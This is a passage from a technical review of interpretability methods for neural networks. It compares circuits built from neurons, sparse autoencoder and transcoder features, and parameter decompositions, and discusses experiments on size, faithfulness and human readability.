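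That makes them well defined, but it doesn't make them the operations the network learned. Suppose a head copies two features. It reads the first along f₁ and writes it along e₁, and reads the second along f₂ and writes it along e₂. Let all four vectors have length 1, with e₁ and e₂ at right angles but f₁ and f₂ only 60 degrees apart. Then

M = e₁f₁ᵀ + e₂f₂ᵀ, MᵀM = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ.

The eigenvectors of MᵀM point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, with singular values of about 1.22 and 0.71. Neither direction corresponds to a single feature, since the first reads and writes a mixture of both and the second carries their difference. The decomposition therefore spreads each of the two copying operations over both directions. A mask that keeps only one direction damages both operations, and a researcher who needs just the first feature has to keep both directions.

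If f₁ and f₂ are also at right angles, both singular values are 1, and any rotated pair of directions fits the matrix equally well. The decomposition is certain to recover the head's operations only if they read along perpendicular directions, write along perpendicular directions and have different strengths. Nothing in training is known to enforce these conditions. LIB avoids part of the difficulty by rescaling the activations first. If there are no more features than dimensions, features that vary independently end up at right angles after the rescaling, however close their original directions were.

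Interventions provide better evidence than the decomposition. On the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues found directions in the copying matrices that favour "he" or "she". They replaced each direction's activation with its average for the opposite gender and scaled up its singular value (by 20 in one experiment). With the largest multipliers, this reversed nearly all the predictions. These directions can control the pronoun, but an effect that needs such amplification doesn't show how much they contribute at normal strength.

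Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to meaningful subroutines. They also note that their masks can only choose among fixed directions, and that analyzing each matrix separately may miss computations that involve several. A more direct test of this assumption would split the same matrices along other sets of directions, train masks the same way, and compare how many terms each version needs. If singular directions needed far fewer terms, that would be evidence that the network's operations lie close to those directions. If a random rotation of the terms did almost as well, the compactness would come mostly from training the masks.

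## Do learned dictionaries give smaller circuits than neurons?

A rotation or a singular value decomposition gives at most as many directions as a vector has dimensions, which is too few if the network uses superposition. A learned dictionary can have many times more. Whether dictionary features give much smaller circuits than neurons do depends on which neurons a researcher counts and how the researcher searches for the important ones, although most work on fine-grained circuits has assumed that they do.

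### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a larger, frozen one. Its encoder turns a vector x into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the matching directions:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = Σ f_i v_i + b.

Each v_i has length 1, and f_i measures how strongly feature i is present. In the standard version, training minimises

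‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i.

Minimising the squared distance makes the reconstruction more accurate, while the penalty shrinks the coefficients and drives most of them to zero. Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the others to zero.

The directions v_i are not strictly a basis, because a basis gives every vector exactly one set of coordinates. In the earlier example, the three features 120 degrees apart add up to zero, so f₁ equals both 1·f₁ and 2f₁ + f₂ + f₃. The coefficients add up to 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so the penalty selects the first. A dictionary's coordinates therefore depend on the sparsity penalty as well as on the vector.

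There is a good mathematical reason to think this preference can find the right features. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) connects the preference to compressed sensing, the theory of how to recover a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. In this framework, a network trained for classification recovers the underlying features up to a linear mixing, which sparse coding can then undo. The paper leaves it to behavioural tests to determine whether the recovered features match human concepts.

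The guarantees depend on assumptions, and the penalty can also favour the wrong directions. Suppose a "green" feature and a "square" feature lie at right angles and are both present with strength 1. If each has its own direction, the penalty is the sum of their coefficients, 1 + 1 = 2. A single direction halfway between them represents the same vector with one coefficient, so the penalty is only √2, or about 1.41. If green squares are common, a dictionary with spare directions can therefore lower its penalty by giving them their own direction, even if the network treats colour and shape separately. A circuit in that dictionary has fewer nodes partly because each node combines more features.

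A transcoder has nearly the same form but a different task. It takes an MLP block's input x and predicts the block's output y:

ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out.

Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖². A transcoder has to model how the block computes y, and researchers can replace the block with it. An SAE trained on the same block receives y as input and only has to reconstruct it.

A dictionary leaves an error ε = x − x̂, whereas a change of basis loses nothing because its inverse recovers the vector. The sparsity penalty causes some of this error. If x is exactly f₁ and the dictionary contains f₁, the best coefficient a minimises (1 − a)² + λa, which gives a = 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. The dictionary may also lack directions that the network uses, which adds to the error.

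### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues made the best-known comparison between circuits of features and circuits of neurons. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each of these vectors has 512 dimensions, and each dictionary has 32,768 features, 64 times as many. The model's task was to make a verb agree with its subject, sometimes across an intervening phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

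To rank the features, they estimated how much patching each one between two prompts, which differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, changes the model's preference for one verb form over the other. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so they used integrated gradients. They averaged the slope of this preference with respect to the feature at ten points between its values on the two prompts, then multiplied the average by the difference between those values.

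Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Ablating a few feature nodes also destroyed the performance, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated to have the same effect.

These node counts are hard to compare, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. The circuits could include SAE errors as nodes, and these errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. Each error counts as one node but is a vector with 512 coordinates, so three of them have as many coordinates as the entire 1,500-neuron circuit. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, although removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. An Alignment Forum essay, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, objects that such black-box nodes undermine the purpose of looking for an interpretable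 circuit. However, the errors alone couldn't do the task, since ablating a few features destroyed the performance even when all the errors stayed in place.

The "neurons" in this comparison were also neurons only in a loose sense. They were coordinates of the residual stream and of the vectors that blocks add to it, and the architecture gives those coordinate axes no special role.

### Counting the neurons inside the MLP

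Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with MLP activations, which do have a privileged basis. They used the same four agreement tasks but a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they ranked units on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many features as the vectors had dimensions.

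With integrated gradients for ranking, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores. The outputs are just the activations multiplied by W_out. Each layer also has more activations to choose from (14,336) than outputs (4,096).

The factor of 100 is less surprising given that a random direction is spread across many coordinates. When a neuron's value changes, the output moves along that neuron's column of W_out. If this column resembles a random direction, it effectively occupies about a third of the output's coordinates, so a computation that uses a few neurons looks diffuse in the output. Arora and colleagues also attribute the difference to the privileged basis. They found the same factor of about 100 in Gemma 2 2B and a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B.

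The MLP activations still needed somewhat larger circuits than the SAE features. Arora and colleagues kept the same coordinates and changed the ranking method to close this gap.

### How RelP ranks neurons

Attribution patching takes the least compute of any way to rank units. It multiplies the change in a unit's value between two prompts by the gradient at the original value, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every unit. But a gradient is the slope at a single point, so it can poorly predict the effect of a larger change. For example, Llama's MLPs use the nonlinearity SiLU(x) = xσ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function. This function has its minimum at x = −1.28, where the slope is zero, so the method gives x no importance there, even though setting x to zero would change the output from −0.28 to 0.

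*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an output back to its causes. For SiLU, the method calculates σ(x) on the actual input and then treats it as a constant. The slope at x = −1.28 becomes σ(−1.28), or about 0.22, and multiplying it by x gives exactly the output, about −0.28. RelP also treats the attention pattern and the normalisation divisor as constants.

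Gated MLPs need one more rule because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the output is 6. Multiplying each number by its slope also gives 6, so the two scores add up to 12, twice the output. RelP halves each score so that they add up to 6. Arora and colleagues prove that with this rule the total score stays the same from layer to layer. The method is still an approximation, because an actual ablation would change the factors that RelP holds fixed.

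Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. They summed the scores across each vector's coordinates, so this result applies to whole MLP outputs. For circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M, RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients and took less computation.

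When Arora and colleagues applied RelP to single neurons, circuits of about 200 MLP activations reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching circuits of SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP activations per token across its 32 layers, so 200 is a very small share. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. RelP also slightly improved the circuits of SAE features from MLP outputs, but not those from the residual stream.

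RelP isn't always the better method. Arora and colleagues also tested it on a public benchmark whose units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, where its average error was 0.08, the same as that of a method based on plain gradients.

### Separating the coordinates from the search

Setting one MLP activation to its average removes one neuron's contribution, while setting one coordinate of the MLP output to its average removes a small part of every neuron's contribution. The 100-fold difference therefore reflects how well the computation lines up with each set of axes, although the ranking method may also work better on one set than on the other.

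Changing the ranking method only changes which neurons enter the circuit. Arora and colleagues score every circuit by ablating units in the original model. When RelP finds a smaller circuit than integrated gradients, that circuit was already in the model, and the search using integrated gradients had not found it. Each measured circuit size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, for SAE features as well as for neurons.

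In Llama, the coordinates made a much larger difference than the search did. The result also held when Arora and colleagues ranked neurons on single prompts instead of pairs, and when they ablated units to zero instead of to their average. When the nodes are MLP activations, the test ablates only other MLP activations, so the count of 200 neurons leaves out any work the attention heads do. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow task with highly regular prompts, so other behaviours could need many more neurons.

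### The "Texas" circuit

A harder test is whether anyone can interpret such a circuit. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic had already used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, to study this question in one of their own models. They found one group of features for Texas and another that promotes the names of capitals.

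Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5 per cent of the total for the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 that they excluded by hand, which left 257. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which an automatic system had written in earlier work. These fell into six groups that match those from Anthropic's model: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

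Multiplying a group's activations by numbers between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer in line with the group's supposed role for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. The "state" group had no such effect. Scaling just one neuron in the "say a capital" group by a factor between 0 and 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

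The interventions are good evidence that these 23 neurons influence the answer as their descriptions suggest, but weaker evidence that they make up the circuit. The researchers chose them for their descriptions, already knowing which groups to expect, and the diagram leaves out the other 234 neurons with high scores. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they propose better ways to group and describe neurons.

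The connections between neurons are an even larger obstacle. In a separate test on the agreement tasks, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections, and needed about 100,000 of those connections to pass 80 per cent faithfulness. So even if a circuit has only a few hundred neurons, a description of how they interact may not be compact.

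### Transcoder features that match single neurons

If circuits of neurons and circuits of dictionary features are equally small, they may consist largely of the same units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

They first had to define the input direction of a gated neuron, which reads the residual stream along two. Write g and u for these readings. The neuron's value is roughly gu when g is large, and

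gu = [(u + g)² − (u − g)²] / 4.

The neuron therefore takes large positive values when the input lies along the sum of its two reading directions and large negative values when the input lies along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the positive and negative cases as separate features, so each neuron counts twice. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

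Such features are a minority of each dictionary but activate often. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they make up 5.9 per cent of the dictionary in the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter one. Their share of all feature activations rises from 57.9 to 82.8 per cent. They are much rarer in early layers.

The neuron features also seem to perform most of the transcoder's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of a transcoder, its matrix of local slopes, with that of the MLP it replaces. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while the other features together gave about 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contribution of a group of neuron features lowered accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. The other features also vary more between training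 runs.

They then compared transcoders directly with a pruned MLP, which keeps only its most active neurons on each token (about 50 works well).

| Test | Better result |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing the MLP's output | Transcoders |
| Preserving the model's predictions (KL divergence) | Pruned neurons with a trained correction |
| Classifying text with a few units, 113 tasks | Pruned neurons, or equal |
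| Having a unit for a particular two-word phrase | Transcoders |
| Distinctness of a unit's strongest examples | About equal |
| Distinctness of examples from a unit's full range | Transcoders |

Better reconstruction can come with worse predictions, because later layers may not use some of the variance that a transcoder reproduces. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders learn doesn't affect the model's behaviour. But the comparison isn't entirely even, because the pruned neurons beat the transcoders on KL divergence only after the researchers trained a matrix to correct the neurons' output, partly to minimise that same divergence. Transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct. Without the correction, the pruned neurons did badly on both measures.

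The clearest advantage of transcoders is for specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that detects the phrase. The best neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, where 1 means that a unit always ranks text with the phrase above text without it. But the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons, which responded more strongly to other text.

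A transcoder can also clarify what several neurons do together. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activate, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that dictionaries can resolve some real polysemanticity, but they are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

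### A language model with known units

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true features, so a match with the neurons doesn't show which description is right. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) presents a model for which the answer is partly known. The model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and it learned to write simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active on each token, so its output is exactly a sum of at most 8 vectors from a known list.

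The neurons are fairly easy to describe. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the examples that activated it most strongly, then use the description to predict which new examples would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting text. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons preserved 95 per cent of the probability of the expected next word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each circuit explains only one prompt, so these sizes aren't directly comparable with those of circuits for a whole task.

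The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. Each had 8,192 features with 8 active at a time, the same as the MLP. For every neuron, they found the learned direction closest to the vector the neuron writes.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average best cosine with the true vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The SAE failed even though conditions were ideal. Every output was a sparse sum of directions from a fixed list, and the dictionary was the right size to hold them all. The SAE reconstructed about 96 per cent of the variance but did not find most of the true directions. For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions to a given true direction would have a cosine of about 0.24 with it.

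The transcoder did better, but it also had the same structure as the MLP it was copying, which might explain its advantage. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by changing the number of active features and the rule that selects them, and the transcoder still did better every time. But all the variants had a single hidden layer between two matrices, so the test doesn't show how transcoders would do if the true computation had another form. The transcoder's score is also far from perfect, since a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

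Korznikov and colleagues also used this model to show how neurons can become poor units. They trained an ordinary MLP with only 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. When a given sparse neuron was on, about 20 of the new neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the new MLP's average activity. Each new neuron, in turn, drew 80 per cent of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One new neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Superposition predicts this kind of mixing, and a dictionary is meant to undo it. It is unknown how closely the MLPs of large language models resemble the compressed copy.

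### What people find easier to recognise

The best evidence from human participants comes from image classifiers. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then asked which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones. The unit was either a neuron or a dictionary element derived from it.

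The study has two versions with different experiments. The earlier one, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), reports 560 participants. The later one reports 481, of whom 392 successfully completed the experiments. The later version's results are below. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Network | Control for image category | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
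| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Without a control, participants could solve a trial by noticing that one set of images shows monkeys and the other doesn't. Colin and colleagues therefore matched the categories in the two sets. They still found an advantage for the dictionary, although they say the control was only partly successful. The dictionary elements were easier to recognise in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no reliable trend.

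The 2024 version reported that the networks rely more on dictionary elements than on neurons. In the later version, ablating a dictionary element affected ResNet50's decisions about as much as ablating the matching neuron, and the effect was slightly larger only in VGG16. People found the dictionary elements easier to recognise even where they were no more important to the network.

These dictionaries are also quite different from an SAE. For each neuron, the researchers collected the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the layer's responses to them with ten directions, far fewer than the number of units in the layer. This separates the patterns that excite one neuron, much as the transcoder did for "red", but it doesn't test a large dictionary for a whole layer. People may not need more directions than there are neurons to see a benefit.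 *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, principal components reflected the network's function better than neurons did and were easier to understand, even though they are only a rotation of the neuron basis.

There is less evidence from human raters for language models. Crowdworkers rated Marks and colleagues' SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, but the neurons were again neurons only in the loose sense. *Local vs distributed representations* describes an earlier study in which one researcher scored 162 units from a language model and found the dictionary features much easier to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski used only automated measures. A large study in which people compare MLP activations with dictionary features from the same modern language model would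 fill this gap.

### When size, faithfulness and readability conflict

Choosing a readable circuit often means giving up some faithfulness. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for one of their agreement circuits until it had 86 nodes. They could then describe a plausible algorithm, in which some features detect the subject's number and others carry it past the intervening clause. But this circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so about four-fifths of the model's performance depended on parts that the description leaves out. In Llama, by contrast, 200 neurons reproduce nearly all of the behaviour but are hard to summarise.

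An incomplete description of a circuit is good enough for some purposes, such as an edit that depends on reading a few features correctly. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, it identified the profession only 61.9 per cent of the time, because it had mostly learned to detect gender. A person then removed the features in its circuit whose labels seemed to concern gender. Accuracy rose to 88.5 per cent, although the method was given no examples of male nurses or female professors.

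Showing that a model doesn't use gender at all is harder. Information about gender could also pass through the SAE's error, which a list of readable features doesn't cover, so an auditor needs high completeness and no unexplained remainder. MLP activations suit this task better because they leave out none of the block's computation, but the auditor would then have to work out what hundreds of less readable units do together.

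## Can the weights themselves be split up, or trained, so that computation is concentrated?

Rotations and learned dictionaries both describe a layer's activation vectors with a single set of directions, and every later circuit has to be described in terms of that set. One of the developers of parameter decomposition, a method that splits up a network's weights, proposed a hypothetical model in which this goes wrong. It has 1,000 features for animals, such as "elephant" and "parrot", packed into 50 dimensions of its activations. Directions for 50 attributes, such as size and furriness, span the same 50 dimensions, so the elephant direction is also a combination of attribute directions. Some later circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read an attribute regardless of the animal, such as furriness to predict that a pet might trouble someone with allergies.

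Write f_i for the animal directions and c_i for their strengths, and h_j and b_j for those of the attributes. The activation vector a is then

a = Σ c_i f_i, and also a = Σ b_j h_j.

The animal features alone sum to the whole vector a, and so do the attribute features, so a dictionary with all 1,050 features at their true strengths would add up to 2a. If only the animals are coordinates, a circuit that uses a fact about elephants needs one connection, but a circuit that uses size needs a thousand small ones. If only the attributes are coordinates, the size circuit needs one connection and the elephant circuit needs 50. Halving all the strengths makes the total correct, but every circuit then gets half its input from the feature it uses and half from many features of the other kind.

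Some readers objected that the attributes are the real units, because the model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes and couldn't tell an elephant from a rabbit if both had the same ones. The reply was that this is true but doesn't make the attributes a good basis, since a diagram drawn with them still needs 50 connections for each fact about elephants. A few attributes can also be added to an animal's vector. For example, the vector for "rabbit" plus "cute" still triggers the circuits for rabbits, and it represents a rabbit that is cuter than usual.

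Another objection was that later training could leave the model with no single elephant feature. If the model learned how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble, new circuits might read an elephant direction that includes the score, while old circuits kept reading the direction without it. The reply was that fine-tuning can shift any feature this way, and that a good tool should show two related directions instead of merging them. Much of this dispute is about what counts as a feature. The number of connections doesn't depend on that definition, but the model is imaginary, and its proposer only guesses that real models have many such overlaps.

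### Why weights avoid the double counting

Suppose a weight matrix has one circuit that reads elephants and writes along e₁, and another that reads size and writes along e₂. Then

W = e₁ f_elephantᵀ + e₂ h_sizeᵀ.

The two terms add up to the matrix exactly, even though the elephant direction includes a size component. Each term describes something the network does with the activations, and the two operations don't have to use the same coordinates. A researcher who could recover the terms could read off the features from the directions the terms use.

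Singular value decomposition requires the reading directions to be at right angles, so it blended the two copying operations in the earlier example, where f₁ and f₂ were 60 degrees apart. Parameter decomposition drops that requirement and looks for terms that are each needed on few inputs. On an input at right angles to f₂, only the term that reads f₁ contributes to the output. Both singular directions respond to that input, so neither can be removed. Over many such inputs, the original pair of operations gives the shorter description.

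*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for the components. They must add up to the network's weights, as few as possible should matter on any one input, each should be simple, and removing any combination of the ones that don't matter on that input should leave the output the same. The last requirement took three versions of the method to develop.

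### From attributions to an adversary

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) appeared in January 2025. Each of APD's components had a value for every weight in the network, so storing one took as much memory as storing the whole model. APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered on an input, and gradients can misjudge the effect of removing a component completely. Its tests were on toy models whose mechanisms were known.

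Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, made the components much smaller. Each one belongs to a single matrix and has the form w_c r_cᵀ, which reads along r_c and writes along w_c. (The papers call these subcomponents, since several of them can form a larger component.) A matrix can have more of them than it has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. SPD also replaced the gradients with a second neural network, which predicts an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every component at every token. Training then checks these predictions by running the model with altered weights

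W′ = Σ m_c w_c r_cᵀ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1.

A component with importance 1 has to stay at full strength, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. SPD draws the strengths m_c at random. As with Ahmad and colleagues' masks, training balances accuracy against the number of parts in use, by minimising

KL(y ‖ y_m) + λ Σ g_c^q,

where y is the original prediction, y_m is the prediction with the altered weights, and q is a positive power.

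Suppose component A adds 5 to a logit and component B subtracts 5. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, but removing both changes nothing, so a method that tests only their joint removal could wrongly classify both as unimportant. With many components, the damaging combinations of removals can be too rare for random sampling to find. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in May 2026, therefore also uses gradient ascent to find the strengths, within the permitted ranges, that damage the output most. It trains the components to preserve the output under these strengths as well as random ones.

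VPD also adds a penalty on how often a component is important. Two components that write along the same direction can merge into one, because

w r₁ᵀ + w r₂ᵀ = w (r₁ + r₂)ᵀ.

If the network never needs two components on the same input, the importance penalty is no higher for a merged component than for the separate ones, even though the merged component combines two unrelated jobs. The new penalty grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a component is used, so it is higher for one component that matters on 2 per cent of tokens than the total for two that each matter on 1 per cent. A final term keeps the remainder (the part of the weights that the components don't cover) small.

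### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model they had trained. It has four layers, a 768-dimensional residual stream, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the embeddings. VPD had 38,912 components available and used 9,972. Overall, this was fewer than the 18,432 terms that singular value decomposition of the same matrices would give, although VPD had room for more. On average, 205 components were important at each token, or 2.1 per cent of those in use.

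The researchers judged the reconstruction by measuring the loss with different components left in, always without the remainder. They also expressed each loss as how much of the original training run it took to reach it.

| Components left in the network | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
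| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the components reproduce the model closely, but keeping only the important ones gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. Leaving the others in at random strengths works better than removing them, so together they still contribute something. The paper notes that a large SAE on a single layer of GPT-4 scored 10 per cent on the same scale, although the models are too different for a close comparison.

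VPD does badly against a more persistent adversary. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst strengths, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant components therefore ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think the method can improve here, but they don't want complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can combine random noise from unused parts of the network into a large effect. They have no rule for how much robustness is enough.

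VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way for a given number of active units. This comparison favours VPD because it trains on the model's final output and ordinary transcoders do not. When the researchers trained both on the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it did better when the test differed from the training objective. A language model rated VPD's components about as coherent as ordinary transcoder features when components with an importance below 0.1 were ignored.

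Transcoders and VPD differ most clearly in how they use extra capacity. A larger transcoder dictionary tends to replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, and in the limit it could memorise every training example separately. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times the original number of available components, the number it used hardly changed. VPD's random and adversarial tests discourage splitting. If a general operation were split into many overlapping special cases, the cases marked unimportant would sometimes be switched on together, and their outputs would add up to something too large.

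In the online discussion of VPD, one reader worried that the method depends on each component mattering for only a few tokens. The reply was that VPD had easily found a pair of components that matter on nearly every token, though several circuits in one layer, all in use on every token, would be hard to separate.

### Attention spread over several heads

That pair of components belongs to the second layer's attention block, where many heads attend to recent tokens. One head attends mostly to the previous token, and earlier researchers would probably have called it the "previous-token head", but several others do something similar. VPD found a component in the query matrix that is important on 96.7 per cent of tokens and one in the key matrix that is important on 99.8 per cent. Both have substantial weights in more than one head.

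Large weights in several heads are weak evidence on their own, because VPD splits the combined matrix for all the heads and its objective doesn't confine a component to one head. Ablation gives better evidence. Removing the query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query component changed it very little. Subtracting the pair's contribution to the attention scores also removed this attention from every head that had a moderate or strong amount of it. So an operation that looks diffuse when described head by head can be described compactly as an interaction between two components.

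The same query component works with a second key component, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they make several heads attend to the last boundary in the text, at distances that vary by head. A more selective query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It often responds strongly without being important to the output, but tends to become important when the verb follows "it" or "there", because it pairs with two key components that respond to those words. The researchers describe this detector as overzealous because it also connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

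Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a component that responds to the start of an emoticon, changing its writing direction so that the model would continue with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects. The researchers also chose this task because the model had components devoted to it.

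### How a small circuit can pass the usual tests

Faithfulness and completeness are each measured with one particular ablation. Suppose a network's score is the sum of 198 units, of which 100 add 1 and 98 subtract 1, so the total is 2. A circuit made of any two positive units scores 2 when everything else is ablated, and the network without them scores 0. Its faithfulness is 1 and its completeness is 0, which are the ideal values. But the same is true of all 4,950 possible pairs of positive units, and none of them explains how the network gets a score of 2. An adversary can ablate only the other 98 positive units, which lowers the score to −96. To withstand every such choice, a circuit has to include nearly all of the units.

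Bushnaq and colleagues saw something similar when they looked for the components that predict "her" after "The princess lost". They trained new importances for this one prediction, once without an adversary and once with one.

| | Without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the circuit | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her", all others removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her", adversary chooses what to remove | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

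The six-component circuit is easy to read. Four components carry to the next token the information that a princess is female, and two detect the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun. The circuit even works when "lady" replaces "princess". But it omits the parts that favour other words, so it is more confident than the original model, which gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The 150-component circuit survives the adversary much better, though not completely, and the researchers don't claim to understand all of it.

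Their bracket example shows how misleading the weaker test can be. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the output of attention in the second layer lowers that to 0.015, so the model needs that output to make the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same components from a circuit of 158. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1, as if the attention output didn't matter. When the adversary chose what to ablate, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the real model's 0.015.

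The paper concludes that the problem probably affects much of the work that finds circuits by training masks. This would include Ahmad and colleagues' masks. The 3 per cent of singular directions they kept for pronouns may well be enough for the task, but the full model may still use some of the other 97 per cent when it performs the task.

### Training a network with few connections

Parameter decomposition looks for better units in a network that has already been trained. An alternative is to train a network whose own units are simple. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) does this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero.

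Zero weights distinguish the native axes from other bases, because a rotation generally makes those weights nonzero. A neuron with reading weights (1, 0) takes input from one coordinate of the residual stream. After the rotation R from the earlier examples, its weights become (1/√2, 1/√2), so it needs two connections to do the same thing. Limiting a network to very few connections therefore creates a pressure, absent in ordinary networks, to put each variable on its own axis.

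Gao and colleagues trained models to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each node location to be nonzero.

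To measure how compact the computation was, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained masks to find the circuit, the smallest set of nodes that could reach a chosen loss when every other node was replaced with its average value. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads or writes one coordinate of the stream. When sparse and dense models had the same loss on general text, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

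Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights between the nodes left after pruning. They prune nodes but not individual edges, so the count for a dense model includes every connection between the remaining nodes, even negligible ones. This may explain some of the 16-fold difference.

The circuits are unusually easy to follow. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Early in the network, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The researchers chose three tasks because they seemed simple, and spent about a day of work on each.

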